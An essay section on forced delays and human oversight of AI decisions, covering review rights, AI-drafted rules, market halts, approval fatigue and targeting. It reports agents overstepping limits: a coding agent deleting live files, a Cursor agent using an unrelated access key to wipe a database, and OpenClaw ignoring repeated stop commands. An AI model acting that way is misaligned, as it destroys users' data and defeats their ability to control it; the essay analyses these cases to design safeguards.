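| A person decides after AI screens the applicants, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can have a person review the decision | 15.6 |
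| An applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The right to a review is the best test of whether job seekers value a safeguard for the mistakes it can fix. A system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants gives a reviewer three times as many mistakes to fix as one that rejects 10%. If job seekers had valued the review in proportion to those mistakes, with an average value of 15.6 points, it would have been worth about 8 points at the lower error rate and 23 at the higher one. Its value actually changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

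This suggests that people value a right to object partly for its own sake. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the job seekers didn't know how well the reviews worked and may not have done this kind of arithmetic. The lowest error rate was 10%, so the experiment can't show what they would want from a nearly perfect system. None of the options involved a longer wait. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that people judge a decision fairer if they have had a say, even when they spoke too late to change it. Acceptance is therefore a risky test of legitimacy, since people might accept a decision after a sham hearing.

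People's demands also depend on the stakes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment in which people considered fully automated decisions by public authorities illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI only supported a human decision-maker. A British study of applications for parking permits, which probably matter less to most people than a job, found that accuracy and an appeals system both made people more willing to accept AI. Horvath, one of its researchers, says in the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* that people will give up heavy human supervision if the technology works.

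People show little sign of trusting a machine more simply because it is slow. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In two of them, participants imagined predicting students' success or a product's sales with advice from either a colleague or an algorithm. They thought a colleague's prediction was more accurate if it came "after a long pause" than "immediately", but they thought an algorithm's prediction was less accurate if it was slow.

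Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. But they thought predicting was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they didn't think better of an algorithm that seemed to put in more effort. The effects were small, and the algorithms in these studies were statistical tools, which people may not expect to deliberate.

People may see language models differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model, GPT-4o, wrote all the replies. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness 5.76 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing. The delay did not significantly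 affect how much participants trusted the information.

Both groups of researchers studied advice that people were free to ignore, and Tan and colleagues' delays lasted only seconds. We can't tell from either result how someone would feel about a machine that refused her a loan after three days instead of three seconds.

These results show that an operator can influence people's opinion of a machine by changing its timing. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was could "just make it slow". Efendić's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that managers should adjust response times so that staff trust algorithms more, on the grounds that algorithms tend to be more accurate. But a pause that only makes a machine look thoughtful gives people no new reason to accept its decision. Neither would a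 forced delay that gave them no way to object, even if it raised approval in surveys.

### When machines write faster than people can read

Governments have begun to use AI to write rules as well as apply them. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules, which cover areas such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines, can take months or years to write. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that producing a draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

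Faster drafting doesn't by itself shorten the public's time to object, because notice and comment comes after the draft. It could even allow more time. An agency that normally spends a year drafting a rule and two months taking comments could draft it in one month, take comments for four, and still finish nine months sooner.

The number of rules is a bigger problem. Suppose volunteers at a road safety charity can spend two hours a day reading proposed rules, and each proposal is open for 60 days. They have 30 hours for each proposal if four are open at once, but only three hours if 40 are. The agency would have to keep all 40 open for 600 days to give them 30 hours for each. A 60-day delay that was long enough when people wrote the rules can therefore be too short when a machine writes many more of them.

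The department's plans also raise doubts about what the public would be reading. One employee recalled that the presenter at a demonstration in December 2025 dismissed most of the text in the preambles to rules as "word salad". Agencies explain their reasons in the preamble, and people can't answer reasons that nobody had. Another employee said that the sample document Gemini produced seemed to lack the text of the rule. Federal agencies also already use AI to sort public comments. If one machine writes the rule and another summarises the objections, the comment period may pass without anyone who could change the rule reading an objection to it.

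STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how a leading conference in theoretical computer science is dealing with a similar flood. AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Its committee expected at least 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and feared that its 99 members could no longer have meaningful discussions about that many papers. The committee was concerned about the quality of the conference rather than legitimacy, but it faced the same shortage of human reading time.

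The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public and put the authors' names on them, rather than simply giving itself longer to read. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but an author must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper because the talk is poor. Every submission therefore takes some of an author's time, even if AI can write the paper in an afternoon.

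Submissions exceeded previous levels despite the limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each committee member even if only one member reads each paper. There might have been more without the rules, but the rules don't restrict how many authors can submit. ICLR, a machine learning conference, instead restricts submissions from authors who don't supply a reviewer, so that those who add to the reading also help with it.

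AI can also help with the reading. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can make reviewing faster and better. STOC lets reviewers use language models, but asks that the models "support, not replace, their judgment". The same help would let the road safety charity discard irrelevant proposals quickly and spend its three hours on the parts that mattered.

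A government could borrow from these rules. An agency might limit how many proposals it has open at once for the same industry, or extend the comment period when more are open. It could also require a named official to explain each proposed rule in public and answer questions about it without a machine's help. That would give the official a reason to read each draft first, and probably to publish fewer.

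## Speed of action: harm done before anyone can step in

People take time to carry out decisions, which often lets someone else stop a bad one. The second Athenian galley could stop the executions at Mytilene only because the first also needed time to cross the sea. A clerk shredding the wrong files gets through a few boxes before a colleague asks what he is doing. No law imposed these delays, which may be why the usual four reasons for waiting don't cover them. A machine that acts in seconds removes the delays, so even a rare mistake can do all its harm before anyone steps in.

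How much harm it does depends on the response time, the time from the start of a harmful action until someone able to stop it does so. If the harm builds up steadily, then until there is nothing left to lose:

harm = rate of harm × response time

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. Someone who took 30 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 14,000 files. Holding each deletion for a while before it takes effect reduces the loss to:

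harm = rate of harm × (response time − delay)

If the delay is longer than the response time, nothing is lost.

| Response time | Files lost if a person deletes one a second by hand | Files lost at the agent's speed | Files lost at the agent's speed, with each deletion held for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 2,300 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 14,000 | 0 |
| 90 seconds | 90 | 42,100 | 14,000 |
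| 10 minutes | 600 | All 48,218 | All 48,218 |

A person can also delete a whole project with one badly written command, so the speed isn't new. But an agent may write and run such commands all day without anyone reading them.

### Three agents that people couldn't stop in time

The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also damaged the local record of past versions. By the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something, the script had finished.

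All of this comes from one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post has disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The old mirror accounted for 7,332 of them, and the developer believes the rest were live files.

Making the agent wait before it ran the script would have helped only if someone had used the time to read the script. The mistake was already in the script, so a second model might have caught it in a minute. The lack of a backup was a more serious problem. The developer admitted having no current copy anywhere else, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised this. A limit on deletions would also have helped. The mirror held about 7,300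 files, so a limit of 8,000 would have let the script finish its intended job and kept the loss of live files to 8,000 at most, even with nobody watching. Slowing the script to one deletion a second would have saved more files if someone attentive had been watching, but the intended job would have taken two hours.

In the second case, a single command wiped out the main database of PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Aquino (2026) interviewed the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. Crane had an agent from the company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems. When a login credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access key in an unrelated file and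 used it to send the command. The whole incident took nine seconds. Crane was watching, but he understood what had happened only when people began texting him that systems were down.

No one could realistically have reacted in time, but Railway already had a suitable delay. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a command sent by a program took effect at once. The delay therefore didn't cover programs, which needed it more because they act faster than people. Railway already knew about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its help forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion by program was immediate and permanent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.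 Crane says he had alerted its chief executive within ten minutes, so that delay would have been ample.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, because a key that could only change web addresses could not have deleted a database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), the founder says that he created the key to manage web addresses, and that Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He also says that Railway offered no way to restrict keys. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed and that this one had the broadest access possible, but concedes that the process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious.

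Crane and Railway also disagreed about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and he first restored the business from a three-month-old copy. Railway says it also keeps copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. By then rental firms had spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they couldn't see. A backup prevented permanent loss, but an undo button could have restored the data within minutes.

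In the third case, the user noticed the problem early and still couldn't stop the agent. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a small computer at her home or office. Willison (2026) reproduces her February 2026 post and describes her screenshot. She had told the agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's context, and her instruction was lost. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote (also quoted in Ahmed, 2026), and she had to run to the computer.

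Her response time was therefore at least three minutes, though she was alert and reading the agent's messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw's built-in stop command is a message containing only the word "stop". Yue had added other words. If the readers were right, much of her response time came from not knowing which words worked, and a large red button would have shortened it.

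Reports differ on how much mail she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. She may have been able to recover the mail, because the screenshot includes a command to move old mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

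Holding each deletion for ten minutes would probably have given Yue time to reach the computer. But she had asked only for suggestions, and the agent didn't need permission to delete mail to make them. If it had been able to read her mail but not change it, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

More reasoning is a poor substitute for such limits. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents went beyond what users had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Raising the models' reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The researchers built the tasks around situations likely to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work is probably different.

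Permissions can't prevent every accident, because an agent that tidies files has to be able to delete some. A delay or a backup still helps when the agent misuses a permission it needs.

### Trading programs and market halts

Financial markets had this problem long before language models, because trading programs act far faster than the people who run them. On 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were rapidly trading contracts with one another, which raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. It finished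 in about 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

The rate of harm can therefore grow while people are still working out what is wrong. A calculation from the first few seconds would have underestimated the damage. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this one sale caused, but it is clear that futures prices dropped more than 5% in under five minutes.

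An automatic rule then stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Nobody can rethink an investment in five seconds, but trading programs had time to receive new information and submit new offers, and the regulators found that more buyers appeared. We can't know whether prices would have recovered without the halt. Individual shares had no such halt that afternoon, and some briefly sold for a penny.

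The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how long a response can take even when staff are at their desks. On 1 August 2012, an old function started running again on one of the firm's eight servers, the only one that had not received new trading software. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Stopping all trading after 30 seconds might have kept the loss to about $5 million.

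While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function then started on those servers too. Before the market opened, an automated system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but they didn't act on them. An extra hour's delay would have done little good if they had kept ignoring the emails. The main safeguards Knight lacked were a limit on its total position that would automatically block further orders, and a way to stop trading before anyone understood the fault.

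Several forced delays now operate in US share trading, on very different scales.

| Rule | Trigger | Length | Who can use the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 15 minutes for the first two levels, except late in the day; the rest of the day for the third | People and programs |
| Pause in one share | The share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds | Usually 5 minutes | People and programs |
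| Order delay on the IEX exchange | Every incoming order | 350 millionths of a second | The exchange's computers |

The stock exchange IEX delays orders by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. This gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can take advantage of an old price. Even a delay too short for a person to notice can therefore protect people if a machine uses it on their behalf.

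It is hard to tell whether halts make markets behave better. The 7% fall triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell further by the close on three of those days, ending down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%, and finished the fourth down 5.2%. It never reached 13%, which is consistent with the halts having helped, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

A badly designed halt can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. Traders had good reason to sell before a halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule that night. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 article by Hui Chen and three co-authors, uses a mathematical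 model to show how a halt can make prices more volatile and make the market more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

This problem depends on traders competing to get out first. It wouldn't affect a limit on how many files one agent may delete, although an operator in a hurry might split a large job into smaller ones to stay below the limit. Deleted files can't recover by themselves the way a share price can after a five-second pause, so halting a destructive agent is useful mainly because it protects what hasn't yet been destroyed.

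### Delaying the effect instead of the decision

A forced delay can come before a machine decides or between its decision and the final effect. If Railway had made every agent wait 48 hours before deciding whether to delete a volume, Crane wouldn't have known what the agent would choose, and sitting idle wouldn't have made the agent more likely to choose well. If the agent decides immediately but the deletion becomes final only after 48 hours, people have time to examine the decision and reverse it. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

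A cooling-off period for a machine's actions has the same weakness as a homeowner's right to cancel, because it only helps if someone notices and objects. If a deletion sits in a queue for two days and changes nothing in the meantime, people may not notice it until the data is gone. It can be safer to take the data offline immediately and destroy it later, because the people who need it will soon complain. But this relies on an outage to alert people, so it would be a bad choice for a hospital's patient records, where a separate warning to staff would be better.

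The delay should be longer than the slowest likely response, not the average one. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, while Crane was at his computer. At a firm that had already closed until Monday, a 48-hour delay would run out on Sunday afternoon with nobody at work. The FTC's rule for doorstep sales avoids most of this problem by counting business days.

Delaying an action's effect needn't slow the agent down much. A file system can hide a deleted file from the agent but keep it on disk, so the agent can continue working. Railway can also collect an agent's changes and show them all to the user before any takes effect. The user can then see, for example, that ten individually sensible changes would together take a website offline. An agent that had to wait a minute before every step would spend 100 minutes waiting over 100 steps, most of them harmless.

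Keeping things that someone wanted to delete also causes problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another thread on Railway's forum, a user can't restart a service because the old volume still takes up space during its 48-hour grace period. The user asks for a way to force the deletion. Railway could provide one, but an agent with the right access might use it too, and the delay would then not protect against that agent. Giving the user temporary extra space would be safer.

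Some actions can't be undone, so any delay has to come before them. A system can hold an email in its outbox for ten minutes, but once a stranger has read a customer's medical history in it, deleting the email won't make him forget what he read. Similarly, a robot that knocks down a wall can't restore it from a backup.

Markets also separate a trade from its final effect. Buyers and sellers agree on a price in a fraction of a second but exchange the money and shares later. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the fall. They cancelled far fewer of Knight's trades, and only in a handful of shares with very large price moves. Other traders had relied on those trades and may already have resold what they bought. Once other people have acted on a decision, undoing it can make them bear the loss instead of the person who made the mistake.

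### Attackers who don't wait

A rule that forces a delay won't slow a criminal's software, so making a defender wait can increase the harm. Suppose an intruder is copying 500 customer records a second. A security agent that could disconnect him in two seconds would limit the loss to 1,000 records. If a rule made it wait another minute, he would get 31,000. The formula is the same as before, but here the delay lengthens the response time, so the harm lasts longer instead of ending sooner.

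The objection is right about acts that stop or contain an attack, such as disconnecting a computer, blocking a payment or suspending an access key. These are usually easy to reverse, so the agent should act first and let someone check afterwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspicious login comes from an intruder, who would cost the firm $500 a minute. If the login is genuine, locking the customer out costs $20 a minute. During the check, leaving the account open costs an average of 0.1 × $500 = $50 a minute, while locking it costs 0.9 × $20 = $18. Locking the account is cheaper whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 4%.

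False alarms can still do serious damage. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman that a security agent that makes a mistake may block legitimate customers and cause "massive revenue loss". An attacker might set off alarms on purpose to make the agent lock everyone out. A firm can let the agent suspend a few accounts instantly but require a person to check before it suspends more. A similar limit on deletions would have contained the script that followed the junctions.

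Calling an act defensive isn't enough to exempt it. The PocketOS agent was also trying to fix a problem. An agent that finds a virus on a server can disconnect the server now and wipe it tomorrow, after someone has checked that it doesn't hold the only copy of the accounts. The agent should also wait before striking back at the attacker's computer, because that computer may belong to a hospital whose systems the attacker has taken over.

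A delay built into the system can also slow an attacker. If he steals a key and orders Railway to delete a database, the 48-hour hold applies to him as it would to an agent that had made a mistake. He can't destroy the data before the owner wakes up, unless the key also lets him turn off the hold. The hold doesn't stop him from copying the data, though.

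## When a person decides and a machine carries it out

People and machines often share a decision. A person may tell an agent what to do, approve what it proposes, or receive what it has bought for her. A reason for waiting that doesn't apply to the machine may still apply to the person, so we have to consider each separately.

### An angry instruction

Suppose a nurse quarrels with her manager at the end of a bad shift and tells the AI agent on her phone to resign for her. The agent writes the letter and sends it within a minute. The emotional reason for waiting applies to the nurse just as it would if she had written the letter herself, because she is upset and will probably have calmed down by morning, even though the agent doesn't need time to calm down.

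The agent has also removed the effort that used to slow her down, because she can now resign or sell all her investments with a one-sentence instruction. Without it, she would have had to look up her notice period and put her reasons in writing to resign, or find her passwords and fill in a form for each fund to sell. No law required that effort, but it took time, and some people presumably gave up halfway.

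The agent may hide her anger from other people too. A manager who gets an incoherent message at midnight may wait until morning to act on it, but a courteous letter with the correct notice period looks like a considered decision.

Safeguards against an agent's own mistakes will often miss this problem, because the agent is doing exactly what she asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes using a model to score risky sessions with the company's coding agent on how severe the harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This is a sensible way to find an agent's errors, but a resignation sent on a direct order would not count as one.

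Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, suggests that the law might require agents to ask a person to reconfirm any transaction above a certain value. Busch is writing about shopping, but the same rule could cover the sale of someone's savings. If the agent asks immediately, a person who gave the instruction in anger will still be angry when she answers. The agent would do better to write the letter now and ask her about it the next day.

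Waiting overnight does little harm with a resignation, but it can lose money on a sale. If the nurse has $80,000 in shares and the price falls 5% by morning, she loses $4,000 by waiting. She may also have been frightened by a falling market, and a lower price the next day could frighten her more. The agent could sell half at once and ask her about the rest later, which would halve both the loss from waiting and the harm if she regrets selling.

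An agent also gives people an easy way to impose delays on themselves, which Elster thought they might lack. On a calm Sunday, the nurse could tell it to hold any resignation until the morning after she asks to send it. She might later try to cancel that instruction in a rage, which is the problem Vermeule saw in legislatures that suspend their own rules, so the agent could also hold any change to the instruction overnight. She could still write to her manager herself, but that would take the effort the agent had spared her.

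### A shopping agent and the right to withdraw

Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* (2026) explains that, since 19 June 2026, online traders in the EU must provide a "withdrawal button" on their websites and apps so that consumers can use their 14-day right to withdraw. Busch points out that such rules are designed for a person clicking through a screen. Many agents deal with shops through an API, which lets programs exchange messages directly, and never encounter a button. Busch asks whether traders should have to offer a "withdrawal API" too. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) had already recommended that traders design their sites so that a consumer's digital assistant can withdraw for her.

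When an agent buys a pair of boots, no salesman has pressed the consumer, so she doesn't need the time away from pressure that the right of withdrawal gives a doorstep buyer. But the agent may have encountered a countdown timer or a warning that only two pairs were left. Busch expects agents to resist such tricks better than people do, but calls this benefit "plausible but unproven". The European Law Institute thought that a time-limited offer could sway a digital assistant just as it sways a consumer. If an offer did sway the agent, the 14-day withdrawal period would help only when someone reviewed the purchase.

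The need to inspect the goods hasn't changed. An agent can read a thousand reviews of the boots but can't try them on. The consumer finds out whether they fit when the parcel arrives, so an agent that handles returns has to ask her.

The 14 days also serve a new purpose, because the consumer may never have seen the contract. The European Law Institute starts from the position that a digital assistant's actions count as the consumer's own, and that the trader owes her the same duties as if she had bought the goods herself. She therefore needs time to find out what she has bought and object if she doesn't want it. This is close to the legitimacy reason, although she chose the assistant and can change its instructions. The 14 days also give her a chance to catch the assistant's errors, such as ordering the wrong size.

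She can do this only if she knows about the purchase. A parcel is hard to miss, but the 14 days for a subscription generally start when the agent agrees to the contract, so she may first learn of it from a bank statement after that period has ended. A rule that made agents report every purchase promptly would help her more than extending the period by a few days.

Agents could also make the right to cancel more useful, since Sovern's survey suggested that buyers rarely use it. An agent could remind the consumer of the right on day 12, ask whether she wants to keep the boots, and arrange the return if she doesn't.

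Emotion may matter more when the consumer sets up the agent than when the agent makes a purchase. Busch argues that regulators should focus less on the moment of contract and more on the earlier moment when someone configures and deploys an agent. A salesman could pressure a consumer into giving an agent a large budget, which the agent would then spend without any further pressure on her. Cancelling the purchases one by one would be a poor remedy. It would be better to keep the spending limit low for the first week and let her confirm the higher one afterwards.

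EU legislators have not yet settled these questions. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace one of the main EU consumer laws, and a companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This wording doesn't make clear whether a trader breaks the rule by deceiving only a consumer's software. The European Law Institute had proposed a separate ban on interfaces that impair a digital assistant's ability to choose, and Busch had urged the Commission to deal with agents in the act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists protection where AI agents are involved among the points that still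 need careful thought.

### Agents that take the first offer

Shopping agents may also decide too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. Each customer wanted one to three items from a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 and 300, all invented, and the researchers ran each model five times. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. A customer who paid $20 for a meal with an average price of $20 gained $20 if it met every requirement and lost $20 if it didn't.

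Every model favoured the first offer it received, and third offers rarely succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

A business's position in the search results mattered far less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders, the strongest models chose the business in each position about equally often. These models could apparently handle options that arrived together, but they tended not to wait when options arrived one at a time.

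The acceptance rates don't show how much customers lost, because taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. Other results suggest the loss could be large. In the restaurant market with 100 customers, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

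The researchers also let businesses try scare tactics, such as warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The manipulation they tested had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate. A consumer therefore can't assume that her agent will resist sales pressure.

A short forced delay could correct the preference for first offers. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal, each at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. An agent that takes the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the cheapest pays $9. The market could hold the offers for ten seconds and then show them together. The agent would be waiting for information, which would arrive within ten seconds because the businesses' agents also reply quickly. Businesses would also have less reason to spend money on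 replying faster instead of cooking better food.

### Approving every action

Operators often try to make agents safer by requiring a person to approve each action. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check and published data to justify the change.

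Users had approved 97% of the requests. This alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives enough detail to work out how the two sets of verdicts overlapped.

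| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring a person's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, because the testers rejected about 5% of the 116 that the check allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, we would expect them to have rejected about 16. The testers therefore tended to miss the same commands as the check, but their main problem was that they missed most of the dangerous commands.

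Testers also got worse with repetition. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. They had less to lose in a test environment than someone protecting her own files, and Anthropic had a stake in the result. But manual approval also did worse in Anthropic's data from real use. Of the sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with the automated check. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

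Requiring a person's approval can cause long delays without making the person think more. If the user is at lunch, the agent may wait an hour before she sees its request, and she may then spend three seconds on it. At 100 requests a day, she would spend five minutes considering them. A rule that held each command for another 30 seconds would add 50 minutes of waiting, which she would probably spend on something else. A homeowner given time to reconsider a new roof, by contrast, has one large decision to think about.

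People also avoid being asked for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands of this kind. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. They may have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger, but they had evidently read at least some of the plans. An operator could therefore ask people to judge a few plans and irreversible actions, and let software check the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

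The machine waits for a person's approval so that she can catch errors. She needs enough working time to examine each action, and few enough requests that she will use that time. Even if software catches more mistakes, she may also want a say because the files are hers, though that say means little if she approves everything by habit.

### Choosing targets at speed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

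Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The AI was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

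Even if Petraeus is right, we still need to know what that person examined. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many analysts can work at once and may have reviewed some targets before the war. Forty-two analysts working round the clock could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, while ten could spend only about 14 minutes. Cutting staff can therefore make reviews shallower even if the time before a strike stays the same.

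The causes that officials named suggest that the main reasons for waiting were to gather information and to catch errors, and both apply to the people who chose and approved the target. They needed to wait for a recent image of the site if none existed, or a better check if one existed and nobody looked at it. Delay alone would not have helped in either case. More computation would have helped little if it used the same old imagery, and a second model could easily have repeated the mistake.

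A commander has a strong argument against delay when the target might escape, such as a missile launcher on a truck, but not when it is a building. For buildings, a rule could set a maximum age for the imagery and require someone who did not choose the target to examine it. This check might take minutes with a recent image, or longer if a satellite had to pass over the site first.

The need for legitimacy applies to the people of Minab, but a notice period can't give them the usual chance to object. An army can sometimes warn civilians to leave, but announcing every target in advance would give its enemy time to move weapons. Someone inside the military therefore has to look for the objections that residents would have made, beginning with the fact that the building was a school. Erfan reports that cuts had "gutted" the office responsible for protecting civilians, so the people best placed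 to raise such objections may have been missing.

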